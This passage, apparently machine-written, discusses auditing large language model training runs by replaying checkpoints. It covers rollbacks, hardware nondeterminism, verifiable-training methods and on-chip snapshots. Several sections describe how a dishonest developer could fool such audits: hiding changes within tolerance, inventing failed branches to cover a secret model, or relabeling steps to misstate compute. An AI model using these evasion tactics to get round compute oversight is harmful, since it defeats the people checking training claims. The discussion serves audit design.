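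The overfitting test can confirm the accepted trajectory, but it can't detect branches erased by a rollback, because the rollback also erases whatever the model memorized there. Fixed seeds are a problem when engineers want to change the order of the data after a spike, as Marin did when it replaced its shuffling formula. An auditor would have to accept new seeds midway through the run, and each change gives the developer another chance to choose the seed.

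### Why an honest run may fail a replay

Rollbacks make a run's history branch, so an auditor must know which checkpoint each branch began from. Some changes between checkpoints don't come from training steps. Marin rebuilt an optimizer's state offline, and the K2 Team discarded the flagship's optimizer state between phases. Marin also changed its batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 and back as it moved between sets of chips. The developer has to record each of these changes, or a correctly reported segment will look false to the auditor.

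Whether a run skips a step depends on its recent history. Marin's software set its limit for skipping from the last 128 updates, so an auditor needs the sizes of those updates as well as the weights. Small numerical differences between clusters can also flip the decision. If the limit is 1.00000 and the update measures 0.99999 on one cluster and 1.00001 on another, the first applies it and the second skips it, and the two copies then differ by a whole update. The Ling Team's method mixes skipped data back into later batches, so a flipped decision would also change the data that follows.

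Rounding causes differences in results even when every setting matches, as happened when ByteDance moved a job to fewer GPUs. An auditor could accept results that are close enough, but a forger could then hide small changes within the tolerance. Instability makes the problem worse because a vulnerable model can magnify tiny differences into a spike on one machine but not on another. Jia and colleagues' auditor replays the segments with the largest weight changes, where a forger is most likely to have cheated. In an unstable run, many of those segments would contain genuine spikes, which are the hardest to reproduce.

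*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make replays match exactly. The trainer calculates in a more precise format than the final one and rounds after each intermediate calculation. Results from two chips that differ only in the last digits then usually round to the same number.

The exceptions are values near a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one chip's 2.4999 becomes 2 and another's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows the record. This gave identical FP32 results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. But the largest model tested had 117 million parameters, and calculating in a more precise format would give up much of the speed that leads developers to use BF16.

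*Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every type of hardware do the arithmetic in the same order. It is for a client who hires several untrusted companies to run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverge, then the first differing operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. By halving the range each time, the referee could find one bad step among 450,000 in 19 comparisons.

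The most encouraging evidence that large runs can be reproduced exactly comes from ByteDance, whose engineers fix the order of operations when they look for faulty chips, so that healthy runs match bit for bit. An auditor who could use the same kind of cluster in the same layout might therefore be able to demand an exact match. A single mismatch would not prove fraud, because a faulty chip can silently corrupt an honest developer's run.

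### A false claim of failure

A dishonest developer could also use instability as an excuse, by training a secret model for two weeks and claiming that the time went to a branch that diverged. The reported chip-hours would match the total used, and replays of the accepted trajectory would succeed because that part of the record would be accurate.

If discarded branches don't count toward a compute threshold, a developer could also understate the declared model's compute by relabeling some accepted steps as discarded. Replay should expose this, because the shortened chain of checkpoints would have a gap that honest training could not cross in the declared number of steps.

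To guard against invented failures, auditors could require the same evidence for erased branches as for accepted ones. The developer would submit a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, and auditors would replay segments from the failed branch too. They would check the ordinary training before the spike, since the spike itself might not recur in a replay. Inventing a long branch that passes these tests should take about as much compute as running it, unless the developer finds a shortcut that the tests miss.

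One weakness of that reply is that engineers have little reason to keep checkpoints from a failed branch, so the evidence would usually be gone unless a rule required them to keep it. LLM360 released the spiked branches of K2-65B, which shows that developers can keep such checkpoints.

Exact reproducibility also creates a loophole for overstating compute. The K2-Horizon flagship resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times. In a fully deterministic run, forty identical attempts would produce identical checkpoints. A developer could therefore make one attempt and claim forty, and checkpoint hashes would not reveal the difference.

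Shavit's on-chip snapshots would help in both cases, because they record what the chips were doing at the time. If a hidden model took up 10% of the chip time and inspectors traced 50 random snapshots, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one belonged to the hidden model. The developer would then have to account for weights that match no declared branch. No chip maker is known to have deployed such a system at scale. It also could not cover chips that inspectors don't know about, and a developer with enough of those could train a hidden model without inventing a failed run.
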